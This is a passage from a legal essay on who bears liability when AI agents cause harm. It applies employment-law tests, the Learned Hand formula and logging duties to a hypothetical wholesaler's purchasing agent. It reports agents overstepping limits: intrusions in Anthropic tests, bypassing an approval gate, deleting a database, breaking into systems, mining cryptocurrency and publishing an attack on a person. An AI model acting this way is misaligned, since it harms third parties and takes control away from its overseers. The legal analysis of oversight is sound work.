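Incident rates in tests vary enormously with the tests' design. Anthropic's first search found six runs with serious intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate would be misleadingly low for ordinary agents, because the search covered every run that might have reached the internet and counted only serious cases. It also missed the fourth incident. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. But *Improving our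 alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. Anthropic later built a simulated hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution, with an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In simulated software jobs that could not be completed without crossing a boundary, the older model tried to cross it in about 59% of runs and the newer one in none. The wholesaler might therefore learn little about this month's agent from last spring's incidents, particularly if the software firm has since changed the model.

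The same agent may act differently if the same situation arises again. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model identified its target as real and stopped without being told to, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Nobody knows how often PocketOS's agent would delete the database if it repeatedly faced the same login problem.

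The incidents are still useful in court because they make some kinds of harm much easier to foresee. A deployer who leaves a powerful token within an agent's reach can no longer claim that the result was unforeseeable. But the Learned Hand formula also requires a probability, and to estimate it the wholesaler would have to look at logs from many ordinary purchasing agents, including all those that did nothing wrong.

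## When an agent's departure from its task shifts responsibility

Most of the deployers in these incidents never told the agent to do what it did. That doesn't settle a negligence claim, because a court will still ask whether the deployer took reasonable care. It matters more under vicarious liability, because an employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. Courts have been deciding for nearly two centuries how far an employee must stray before the employer is no longer liable, and a deployer whose agent departed from its task will want to rely on those decisions.

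### Detours and frolics

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a speeding horse and cart ran over a man on a highway. The driver, an employee of the cart's owner, had clearly been careless. But the owner had no business in that neighbourhood, and nobody had driven the cart there for weeks before or after the accident, so the driver and a fellow employee on board may have gone out of their way for their own reasons. The owner lost the case after the judge, Baron Parke, explained that an owner would be liable if his men made a detour to call on a friend while on his business, but not if the driver was on "a frolic of his own".

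*The “Scope of Employment” Problem* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) points out that departures from a task differ in degree. A hungry delivery driver who stops at a restaurant and then continues the round is still at work. It is less obvious whether a driver who takes the truck to a beach far from the route is still at work.

Courts later tried to make the distinction clearer by asking what the employee was trying to achieve. Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency keeps a version of this purpose test. Employees are within the scope of employment while they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. They leave it when they begin an independent course of conduct without intending to serve any purpose of the employer.

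An employee can break an express rule and still be within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses, but one of them pulled across a rival's path and caused an accident. The company had to pay because the driver was trying to win passengers for it. The same company won *Beard v London General Omnibus Company* (1900), in which a conductor injured somebody while trying to turn a bus round himself, because driving was not part of his job.

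The purpose test is hard to reconcile with *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, because the drunk sailor's damage to the drydock did nothing to serve the government. The appeals court instead asked whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the government's activity. Under that test, the court said, the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because its ship added nothing to the ordinary risk that a drunk customer poses to a bar.

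English courts ask how closely the wrong was connected with what the employee was authorised to do. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the House of Lords held the operator of a school boarding house liable for sexual abuse by the warden it had employed to look after the boys. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor with a grudge against the company secretly published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 employees online. His task of passing the data to the company's outside accountants had given him the opportunity, but the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

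### An agent has no friend to visit

All of these tests identify the point at which an employee stops working for the employer and starts pursuing a private interest, such as seeing a friend, having a drink or acting on a grudge. An AI agent has no private interests. Huberman draws here on the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers, who compare computer systems with people who represent others and who, unlike a program, have to put aside personal interests to do the job properly. Huberman concludes that a court can regard a machine's actions as extensions of its deployer's own.

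Many departures look more like *Limpus*, because the agent keeps its assigned goal but uses forbidden means to reach it. IMDA's group heard about a coding agent that had fixed a bug and was ready to add the fix to a company's live software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve such changes but was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step, an important safeguard, and released the fix, but it was still doing the job the company had given it.

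Under the purpose test, a departure of this kind would usually stay within scope. The wholesaler's agent breaks into the spice importer's ordering system to buy spices for the wholesaler. Proof that the manager had forbidden break-ins would not help the wholesaler, just as the printed rule did not help the bus company.

A court would still have to decide whose purpose counts, because section 7.07 refers to what the employee intends and an agent may not intend anything. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical fault, one company's trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The buyer could undo the trades only by showing that the seller had known of the mistake. The majority considered what the seller's programmer knew when writing the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would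 have recognised the price as a mistake.

IMDA notes that it is unsettled whether the majority's approach extends to AI agents, since the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules. The approach would fit poorly here because the engineers who trained the wholesaler's model were not thinking about the spice importer, so their state of mind would not explain the break-in. The dissenting judge's method is more promising, since a court could infer the agent's purpose from what its actions would ordinarily achieve.

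Other departures seem to serve nobody. IMDA mentions an agent that started diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. An employee who did this would be stealing electricity for personal profit, which is a clear frolic, but the agent had no use for the coins and nobody had asked for them. The purpose test would probably put the mining outside the scope of the agent's work, because it served no purpose of the deployer. The deployer would then be liable for an agent that went too far in doing its job but not for one that behaved erratically, though the second may be just as dangerous to outsiders.

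The characteristic-risk test can avoid this result. David Vladeck, a law professor, warned that the comparison with employment may fail if a machine decides for itself what to do. Huberman replies that employers are already liable for acts they never authorised, as in *Bushey*, and would use the characteristic risks of the machine's task to define a "scope of deployment" modelled on the scope of employment. The deployer of a self-driving car would be liable for its driving errors. But Huberman thinks a passenger's death from carbon monoxide poisoning may fall outside that scope if the car, programmed to experiment with energy efficiency, started its engine in a garage to recharge its battery.

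In the garage example, poisoning is not a typical risk if the task is described as driving, but it is a well-known risk if the task is described as letting software start an engine indoors. Huberman accepts that courts do not yet have enough experience to define the scope precisely. As with foreseeability, it may help to consider the agent's access as well as its assigned task. Breaking into a computer is not a typical risk of buying spices, but it may be one when the buyer is an agent that can run code, reach other companies' websites and keep trying after a refusal.

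Under the English test, the auditor's grudge distinguished *Morrisons* from cases in which employers had to pay. An agent has no grudge, so a court would have to rely on the connection between the act and the task. A deployer might therefore be held liable where the employer of a resentful human would not.

### Four questions about the harmful step

*Acting with AI* proposes a way to identify the agent's equivalent of a frolic. The court would classify the step that caused the harm, not the whole incident, by asking four questions about the interaction log:

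1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, in the way that a means ordinarily leads to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step does so if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

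If there is a goal and the chain reaches the harmful step, the agent has used an unauthorised means. The court would then apply the control test, under which the paper usually treats the user like an independent contractor's client. If there is no chain, or if the agent has adopted a new final aim that it never put to a person, it has substituted its own goal, and only this kind of departure counts as a frolic. A "yes" to the fourth question means that the agent should have stopped for approval, but it does not affect the classification.

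In the Davos sponsorship deal, the agent was still pursuing its user's goal. Sebastian Heyneman wanted access to the event, and buying a sponsorship was a way to get it, though an unwelcome one. The paper's example of a substituted goal is a scenario based on lawsuits against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions. Over many conversations, a chatbot begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, and nothing in the log connects this with anything the user wanted.

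The attack on Scott Shambaugh involved both kinds of departure. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs and write a blog. The agent moved towards a goal of its own when it responded to a rejection with a personal attack. It then published the attack using a tool the operator had provided, but without the approval this required.

The break-in by the wholesaler's agent is easy to trace back to its task. The agent was supposed to keep the warehouse supplied, and after emails to the importer went unanswered, it pursued that authorised goal by breaking in, which nobody had authorised.

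The second question leaves a lot of room for argument, because almost any step can look like a means to some goal. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code, for example, so its attack on him might have been an attempt to get the code accepted. Stated subgoals are no more reliable than the rest of a model's written reasoning. If an agent wrote that it was mining cryptocurrency to pay for next month's rice, a court should not accept that the mining was connected to restocking unless the agent's other actions supported it. Tool calls are better evidence because they record what the agent did.

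### Does a substituted goal release the user?

According to *Acting with AI*, the user is no longer vicariously liable once the agent substitutes a different goal. The developer becomes strictly liable instead, because it designed a system that could abandon the shared plan without having to check with anyone.

The first half of this claim follows *Joel v Morison* fairly closely, but the second half needs a separate argument. If a delivery driver takes the van to the beach and knocks down a cyclist on the way, the employer may escape liability, but the cyclist can still sue the driver. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so releasing its deployer could leave an injured stranger without a remedy.

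The developer is meant to fill this gap. But the rule about frolics only decides whether an employer pays. It does not make a manufacturer liable, so the injured person would have to win an ordinary product liability claim against the developer. If the wholesaler's agent started mining cryptocurrency on the importer's servers, the importer would face the usual obstacles to such a claim against the software firm, which might also be bankrupt. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability schemes, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds may work better when the liable party cannot pay.

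The chatbot example hardly tests the release, because the user is the person who was hurt and nobody is asking them to pay. The mining example is a harder test, because the wholesaler chose the agent, gave it network access and hoped to profit from its work. The wholesaler might not even qualify for the release, because it is a deployer as well as a user, and the paper sometimes holds deployers liable alongside developers.

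The release could also reward inattention. A new aim counts as a substituted goal if the agent never proposed it to a person. A manager who asks for daily reports on the agent's plans may see the new aim and become responsible for it, while one who asks for none can say it came as a surprise.

In *Acting with AI*, the release covers liability for the agent's wrong, but users can still be liable for their own carelessness. In the Shambaugh case, for example, the operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

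According to the paper, a user's choice to switch off approvals also becomes part of the log. If the user understood the choice and it was specific and proportionate to the risk, it can increase the user's share of the fault or help the developer argue that the user had accepted the risk. A general permission is not enough, because a user who tells an agent to "send replies autonomously" has not authorised it to invent damaging allegations about a stranger. The design would still be defective unless the developer had provided detailed warnings, narrow permissions or a fresh check before that step.

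These answers remove the worst incentive, because a manager who ignored the log could still be negligent. But they also mean the importer must again prove what the wholesaler should have noticed, which vicarious liability was supposed to make unnecessary. A waiver should not affect the importer either. The user and the developer can agree which of them bears a risk, but the importer never accepted that risk.

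In the paper's account, the user often escapes vicarious liability for an unauthorised means as well as for a substituted goal. The distinction therefore matters more to the developer, who is strictly liable only if the agent has substituted a goal. It would be safer to use the distinction only to divide the loss. The importer could then recover from either the deployer or the developer, and a substituted goal would be a reason for the developer to bear a larger share.

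### Autonomy as a defence

California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system. *Acting with AI* explains that they cannot rely on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. They can still make other arguments, including about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

AB 316 prevents the wholesaler from arguing that nobody is liable because the agent acted by itself. The wholesaler can still argue that it supervised the agent carefully, or that the software firm was at fault. The law also does not make the wholesaler liable for everything its agent does, because the importer still has to establish a claim.

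It is less clear whether the statute would prevent the wholesaler from calling the agent's conduct a frolic. The importer has to prove that the tort fell within the scope of employment, so the wholesaler would strictly be denying part of the claim, not raising a defence. But if the wholesaler's only evidence was that the agent had chosen a goal of its own, the argument would be very close to the one that California has banned. A sensible court would probably reject it unless the wholesaler could show something more, such as that an outsider had taken control of the agent.

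Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to the idea that agents act independently. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would continue to resist "anthropomorphizing" these tools (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Ferguson argued that companies often announce that an agent broke loose, but audit trails later show it following instructions. He added that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

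In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had set their models hacking tasks, though not against real companies. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) observes that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it was given. A deployer can forbid something in writing and still leave the agent able to do it, so an audit trail needs to show both the instructions and the permissions.

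If an agent is a tool like a hammer, its deployer cannot argue that it went on a frolic, but the deployer is not vicariously liable for it either. If a hammer's head flies off and hits a passer-by, the user normally pays only if they were careless, and the manufacturer may pay if the hammer was defective. Treating agents as tools therefore leads back to negligence and product liability, and does not by itself make the wholesaler pay for a departure that it took reasonable care to prevent.

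Ferguson's record suggests that knowledge matters to him too. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented when the agency took action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. Brinsa reports that Ferguson thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

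His remarks in Austin have no legal force, as Brinsa also notes, and the FTC would not decide the importer's claim for damages. But it can investigate how companies control their agents. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson wants to use the agency's existing powers before anyone considers new laws.

An agent's disobedience could help its deployer a great deal under hacking laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Paul Ohm's concern about proving intent covers both civil and criminal hacking laws. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only if a person gains access intentionally. A wholesaler that had told its agent never to break into anything could say that it had no such intention, though the same instruction might make no difference under vicarious liability.

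### Alice's midnight booking

IMDA's case about Alice, whose agent hacked a cloud provider while she slept, shows how these tests work together. Alice had given the agent a secure link to a document with her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she repeated her instruction to ask first before actions such as making purchases or accessing sensitive data. The provider's service agreement allowed the maintenance that made the document unavailable. The hack exposed other customers' documents and kept the service down longer.

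The table shows how each test applies if a court is willing to treat Alice as the agent's employer. The last column covers a variation in which the agent gets the card details and then starts mining cryptocurrency on the provider's servers.

| Test | The hack to get Alice's card details | The mining that follows |
|---|---|---|
| *Joel v Morison* | A detour, because the agent was still on Alice's business | A frolic |
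| Purpose test, section 7.07 | Within scope, because the hack served Alice's purpose | Outside scope, unless the agent was mining to pay for the class |
| Characteristic risk, *Bushey* | Uncertain; unusual for booking a class, less so for an agent that can operate a computer | Uncertain; depends on whether aimless behaviour is a typical risk of running an agent |
| Close connection, England | Probably within scope, because the agent had permission to get the same details from the same provider | Probably outside, because access to the servers was only an opportunity |
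| Four questions in *Acting with AI* | An unauthorised means; Alice is not automatically liable, and the company that built the agent may be | A substituted goal; Alice is released and the developer is strictly liable |

The employment tests mostly treat the hack as part of Alice's errand. The leaked documents do not change this, even though the agent had no use for them. Under *Joel v Morison*, an employer is responsible for an accident during a driver's detour to visit a friend, even though hitting a pedestrian does not help the driver make the visit. Alice's instruction to ask first would not help her much either, because *Limpus* suggests that employers remain liable when an employee ignores a rule to get the job done.

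This would be a harsh result for someone who wanted to go to a popular class. Alice's best argument is that no court should treat her as an employer. English courts look for employment, or a relationship very much like it, before they consider how closely the wrong was connected with the job. A private person who uses an app to run errands does not obviously have such a relationship with the app. The argument is much weaker for the wholesaler, which replaced a human buyer with an agent.

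Without vicarious liability, the cloud provider would have to prove that Alice was careless. IMDA's group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", since the company sold the agent to the general public. She did fairly well by that standard, because she repeated a sensible instruction every time and few people would expect her to stay up until midnight to watch an agent book a class.

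The company that built the agent may point to its terms of use, which said that the agent might take unexpected actions and that users remained responsible for them. Neither the cloud provider nor its customers had agreed to those terms. The company could try to use them to make Alice reimburse it, but IMDA notes that Singapore statutes, including the Unfair Contract Terms Act, limit such disclaimers.

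The provider's own conduct could reduce its damages. In IMDA's scenario, the provider had industry-standard security. Members of the group wondered whether such companies should also take precautions against agents, such as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated visitors out. That seems a lot to expect today, but it may become normal as more people use agents.

### Once the deployer knows

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong ends its example of the driver at the beach by asking whether the employer's knowledge of such trips matters, and it usually does. An employer that lets its drivers take trucks to the beach every week will struggle to call the next trip a frolic. It may also be liable for its own failure to stop a dangerous habit, like the railway whose workers threw firewood from the train.

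Agency law also has a doctrine called ratification. If someone learns the important facts about an act that another person did on their behalf and accepts the benefit, the law can treat them as having authorised it from the beginning. A court could apply this to AI agents only by analogy, but that might be useful in a case where a business discovered how its agent had obtained a cheap shipment and then kept the goods.

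Suppose Alice wakes at eight and finds that she has a place in the class, but the log shows that her agent broke into the provider's servers. If she stops the agent and reports the problem to the company that built it, she has probably done all that anyone could expect. But if she sends the agent to book next week's class under the same conditions, her position becomes much weaker. She now knows that it may ignore her instruction while she is asleep, so repeating the instruction is no longer a reasonable precaution. She would have to take away its access to her card or make the booking herself.

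This assumes that Alice understands what she has read. A line in the log about retrieving a file through an alternative connection may mean nothing to her, even if it would alarm an engineer. The "reasonable non-technical user" standard should apply to her reading of the log as well as to her instructions. A court could expect more from a business, particularly one that had assigned someone to supervise the agent. What the stock manager learns at work also normally counts as the wholesaler's knowledge, even if the owners never hear about it.

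The argument for releasing the user after an agent substitutes its own goal is also weaker once the user has notice. That argument depends on nobody having had a chance to accept or reject the new goal, which is no longer true once the manager knows about it and lets the agent continue. Suppose the agent mines cryptocurrency on the importer's servers for ten days, costing the importer $2,000 a day. The wholesaler's manager reads about the mining at the end of the fourth day and does nothing until the tenth day is over. Even if the wholesaler is released for the first $8,000, it should answer for the remaining $12,000, minus any losses during the time a reasonable manager would have needed to stop the agent. The developer may still owe a share of the later loss, because its design is no safer than before.

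A similar earlier departure can be enough to alert the manager to the risk. The password guessing in the second week involved a different supplier from the later break-in, but anyone reading the log entry could see how the agent might respond when denied access to a supplier's system. If the manager read that entry and left the agent's access unchanged, the importer could base its claim on that decision without having to prove whether the break-in was a detour or a frolic.

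## How much logging and intervention is reasonable

A claim based on what the stock manager read in the second week requires that the wholesaler kept a log and that someone opened it. A wholesaler that did neither might still be liable if a reasonable business would have done both. A court therefore has to decide how much logging, checking and intervention is enough. American judges often use the Learned Hand formula for such questions, named after the federal appeals judge who set it out in a case about an unattended barge.

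### A barge with nobody aboard

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the sinking of the barge *Anna C* in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men working from a tug had badly adjusted the ropes that held it and five other barges to a pier. The barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the employee who looked after the *Anna C*, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

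Judge Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He proposed that the owner is careless if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). The answer varies because a storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger. The burden includes more than wages, since a bargee has to go ashore sometimes and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

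The court decided only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had a good excuse for being away. It left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. Hand added that tying a barge up properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended during the day. By analogy, the stock manager can probably sleep while the agent works, but good limits on the agent's access would not excuse ignoring it all week.

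The court also divided the loss in a way that suits AI agents. A bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from drifting, because the men from the tug would have ignored him. The owner therefore recovered in full for the hole. But a bargee could have called for help before the *Anna C* sank, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. If the wholesaler's agent crashed the importer's system in four minutes on a Sunday night, and the manager ignored an alert about it on Monday morning, the wholesaler's failure to watch might make it liable for Tuesday's lost sales but not for Sunday's.

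### Two thousand actions a week

Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 2,000 actions a week. (These figures are invented and separate from the monthly ones used earlier.) Forty of the actions are high-risk, such as payments to new suppliers, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. Their expected loss is 40 × 1/2,000 × $50,000, or $1,000 a week. The other 1,960 are routine, such as stock queries and price enquiries, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a $200 loss. Their combined expected loss is about $20 a week. Reviewing one action costs $3 of the manager's time.

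| What the manager reviews | Weekly cost | Expected loss | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 high-risk actions, while alert | $120 | $1,000 | 70% | $700 | Yes |
| 40 high-risk actions, while tired | $120 | $1,000 | 10% | $100 | No |
| 1,960 routine actions, while alert | $5,880 | About $20 | 70% | About $14 | No |

A wholesaler that fails to review the high-risk actions is careless under the formula, because it could have prevented $700 of loss for $120. It does not have to review the routine ones, because even a perfect reviewer would cost $5,880 and prevent only $20 of loss.

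Tiredness matters because a reviewer must catch at least 12% of the high-risk errors to justify the $120 cost. The experiments on fading attention suggest that some reviewers would catch fewer. But this would not excuse the wholesaler from reviewing if it could keep the manager alert by sending fewer requests at better times.

Reviewing every action could prevent less loss than reviewing only the high-risk ones. If 2,000 reviews a week left the wholesaler's manager so tired that they caught only 10% of the agent's errors, the wholesaler would spend $6,000 to prevent about $102 of loss. Reviewing only the 40 high-risk actions would have prevented $700.

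Each precaution also changes the value of the next one. Suppose the bank can, at almost no cost, cap the loss from any high-risk action at $5,000. The expected loss falls to $100 a week, and having an alert manager review the 40 actions now costs $120 but prevents only $70 of loss. A deployer with tight limits therefore owes less monitoring than one with loose limits. But a card limit caps only payments, so it would not reduce the need to watch for break-ins.

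### Where the figures come from

No deployer has figures this precise. Htin points out that when a machine part breaks, an engineer can find the sheared bolt and explain what a competent professional should have foreseen, but nobody can do the same for a neural network. Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database so that courts could estimate probabilities. Once a type of failure had been reported often enough, a company could no longer claim ignorance of it as a defense.

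Insurers may be the first to give deployers a financial reason to review high-risk actions. In the example, an insurer might charge $1,000 a week to cover those actions without review and $300 with it. If the insurer had enough data to set that discount, the wholesaler would save $700 in premiums by spending $120 on review, and no one would need to use the formula.

Rough estimates are often enough for a court. In the example, an alert review would still be worthwhile if the expected loss from the high-risk actions were a fifth of the estimate, and reviewing the routine actions would still be a waste if their expected loss were 400 times the estimate. Judges usually tell jurors only to consider what a reasonable person would have done, so the formula mainly helps lawyers and judges organise the argument.

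The number of actions an agent takes matters as much as the risk of each one. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that no responsible director could authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it, because an agent acting at scale without human review can do such serious harm. This claim is about right for an agent with a payment card but too sweeping for one that can only read stock figures.

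### When other businesses do less

The wholesaler may object that no other grocery wholesaler reviews its agent's payments. Hand had rejected this kind of defence fifteen years before the barge case, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, and a gale later sank two of the barges. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at least partly because of one. The two tugs' masters had their own radios, but these were not working, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

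Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios. The court held the tugs responsible anyway, because a suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable and gave great protection. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts ultimately decide what care requires.

Automated monitors may now be where tugboat radios were in 1928. Some companies use them by default, and suppliers sell other safeguards too. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA platform, announced in September 2026, that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. A deployer cannot excuse itself on the ground that most of its competitors have nothing similar. But the tug owners could have bought a radio at small cost and used it straight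 away, while a grocery wholesaler cannot as easily adopt a safeguard that takes a team of engineers to install.

The masters' broken radios also show the risk of relying on informal arrangements. If the stock manager sets up alerts on a personal phone and nobody at the wholesaler checks that they work, the wholesaler can hardly call them its monitoring system.

### What a log should hold

Under the proposal in *Acting with AI*, whichever developer or deployer controls the recording must preserve prompts, tool calls, approvals, the state of the system, the permissions in force and any checks that the agent was still on task. For a month of restocking, a useful log would contain:

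- the exact text of every instruction, with its author and time, because the agent may later be working from a paraphrase
- the agent's permissions at each moment, and every change to them
- the model and version in use, which the software firm may replace during the month
- each tool call and its result
- each request for approval, what the manager saw, the answer and how long it took
- each alert and what somebody did about it
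- evidence of the effect from outside the agent, such as the bank's confirmation of a payment.

The log should record how long each approval took, a detail that is easy to overlook. If the manager approved 40 payments in 40 seconds, the importer's lawyer will want to know. The log should also name the company responsible for the agent. Blycha and colleagues note that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person, which would help an importer that doesn't know whose agent broke in.

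Software should scan every log entry, since no person can read them all. The manager should read the alerts and the high-risk actions, plus a small random sample of the rest. Reviewing twenty routine actions a month would cost $60 and would test whether they are in fact routine. Somebody else, perhaps the owner, should occasionally check that the manager is doing these reviews.

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not cover a purchasing agent, so the time limits for lawsuits are a better guide. England and Singapore generally allow six years to sue in negligence, and many American states allow two or three. A sensible deployer would keep records of high-risk actions, approvals and permissions for that long and delete routine details much sooner. If somebody complains or threatens to sue, the deployer should stop deleting records immediately.

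Deployers have good reasons not to keep everything. A complete log copies suppliers' emails, employees' names and perhaps card numbers into one place, where a thief could steal them all at once. European data protection law also requires businesses to keep personal data no longer than they need it. In Alice's case, a full record of the hack might include the private documents of the cloud provider's other customers, so storing it would repeat the leak. The scaffold can mask passwords and card numbers, and it can record that the agent opened a file but leave out the file's contents. However, an expert may later be unable to reconstruct exactly what the model read. A deployer could keep an encrypted full version of the log for a few weeks and a masked one for years.

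A log is also poor evidence if the agent or the deployer can rewrite it. The scaffold should write entries to storage that the agent cannot alter. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does. Anyone who edits an entry must then recompute every later hash to hide the change. A wholesaler that held the only copy could do that, so it should send the latest hash each day to an outsider, such as its accountant, who can later confirm that the log still matches. These measures cannot reveal an event that the scaffold never recorded.

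### Missing logs and unwelcome knowledge

Courts have long been suspicious of missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce the stones, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Lawyers call this an adverse inference.

Modern American rules are more cautious about electronic records. A federal court may tell jurors to presume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. The rule covers data that the party should have preserved for a lawsuit. A wholesaler that wiped its log after the importer's first angry letter would risk that presumption, but the rule would not apply to one that had never switched logging on.

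*Acting with AI* would close this gap by treating missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective design. A court could also shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the recording. The reason is that the company most likely to be sued usually holds the main evidence, which creates a conflict of interest. IMDA's group similarly suggested studying presumptions and record-keeping requirements that would help injured people obtain proof. The idea is good if courts limit it to what the log would have shown. A missing log might justify assuming that the agent had guessed passwords before, but it should not create a duty of care that the wholesaler never owed. If the software firm decided what to record, courts should draw the inference against that firm.

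Deployers may still fear, with some reason, that their logs will be used against them in court, since a log proves what the manager could have known. But a deployer that keeps no log can be faulted for that, and cannot show that it checked the agent and found nothing wrong. Improving the system after an accident is also fairly safe in American courts, because federal evidence rules generally do not let an injured person use later safety measures to prove earlier negligence.

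### What company directors owe

Company directors have a similar problem, because they oversee far more activity than they can watch. In 1963 Delaware's highest court said directors did not need to set up a "system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* narrowed that idea in 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had agreed to pay more than $160 million after investigations into its payments to doctors, and shareholders blamed the board for not noticing. The court said directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system. It left the level of detail to their business judgement, and said only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable.

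The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), where a bank had paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system or consciously ignore the one they have, but not if they are merely careless.

A decision of August 2026 shows how far this protects directors. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft in flight because workers had removed four bolts and not replaced them. They had not recorded the removal. Shareholders sued the directors, citing what they called dozens of warnings in the board's regular safety reports. The court dismissed the claim (Yim, Cohen and Weiden, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*). It reasoned that reports of continuing problems could show that the system was working, and that the shareholders'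 approach risked turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Routine business risks do not count as warnings, and other warnings count only if the directors saw them, they clearly called for action, and they resembled what later went wrong.

This is a sensible answer to the fear of keeping logs. Three hundred log entries about slow supplier websites should not count against the wholesaler merely because they exist. But the entry about guessed passwords would probably qualify as a warning even under the Boeing test if a director had read it. The manager saw it, it called for action, and it closely resembled the later break-in.

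But the importer should not have to prove bad faith. *Caremark* quoted Learned Hand's view that shareholders had little right to complain about the abilities of a director they had chosen. The importer, however, chose nobody at the wholesaler. Boeing's directors also escaped liability, although some of the problems reported to them had not meaningfully improved. A wholesaler that read about guessed passwords every week while saying it was working on the problem would not deserve the same patience from a stranger.

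Matera (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that when a company lets software do the monitoring, its directors cannot consciously ignore an alert that never appears, but they can notice signs that the monitor is failing. These signs include an oddly steady number of alerts, or outside complaints that do not match the monitor's results. For example, if the wholesaler's monitor reports no problems in a month when two suppliers call about strange log-in attempts, the wholesaler should test the monitor.

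A reporting system also has to cover agents that nobody approved. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have some, often without their directors' knowledge, and argue that directors should still anticipate harm from them. The wholesaler's owners should at least have a list of the agents their staff are running.

### Stopping the agent

The table lists the ways the wholesaler can intervene, in order from before the agent acts to after someone has suffered a loss.

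| Measure | Harm it suits | In the wholesaler's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on access | Instant or irreversible | A card cap and no tool for running code | The job may need the access |
| Confirmation gate | Irreversible, if the action can wait | Payments to new suppliers wait until morning | The manager may approve without reading |
| Alert | Develops over hours | A message after three refused log-ins | Nobody may be awake |
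| Pause | Continuing, with an unclear cause | The scaffold suspends the agent | Other agents or scheduled tasks may carry on |
| Revoked credentials | Continuing despite a pause | The bank cancels the card and staff change the passwords | The agent may have found other credentials |
| Reversal | Complete but repairable | Staff cancel a mistaken order | Nobody can recall leaked data |
| Notice to victims | Complete but still spreading | Somebody telephones the importer | It cannot prevent the first loss |

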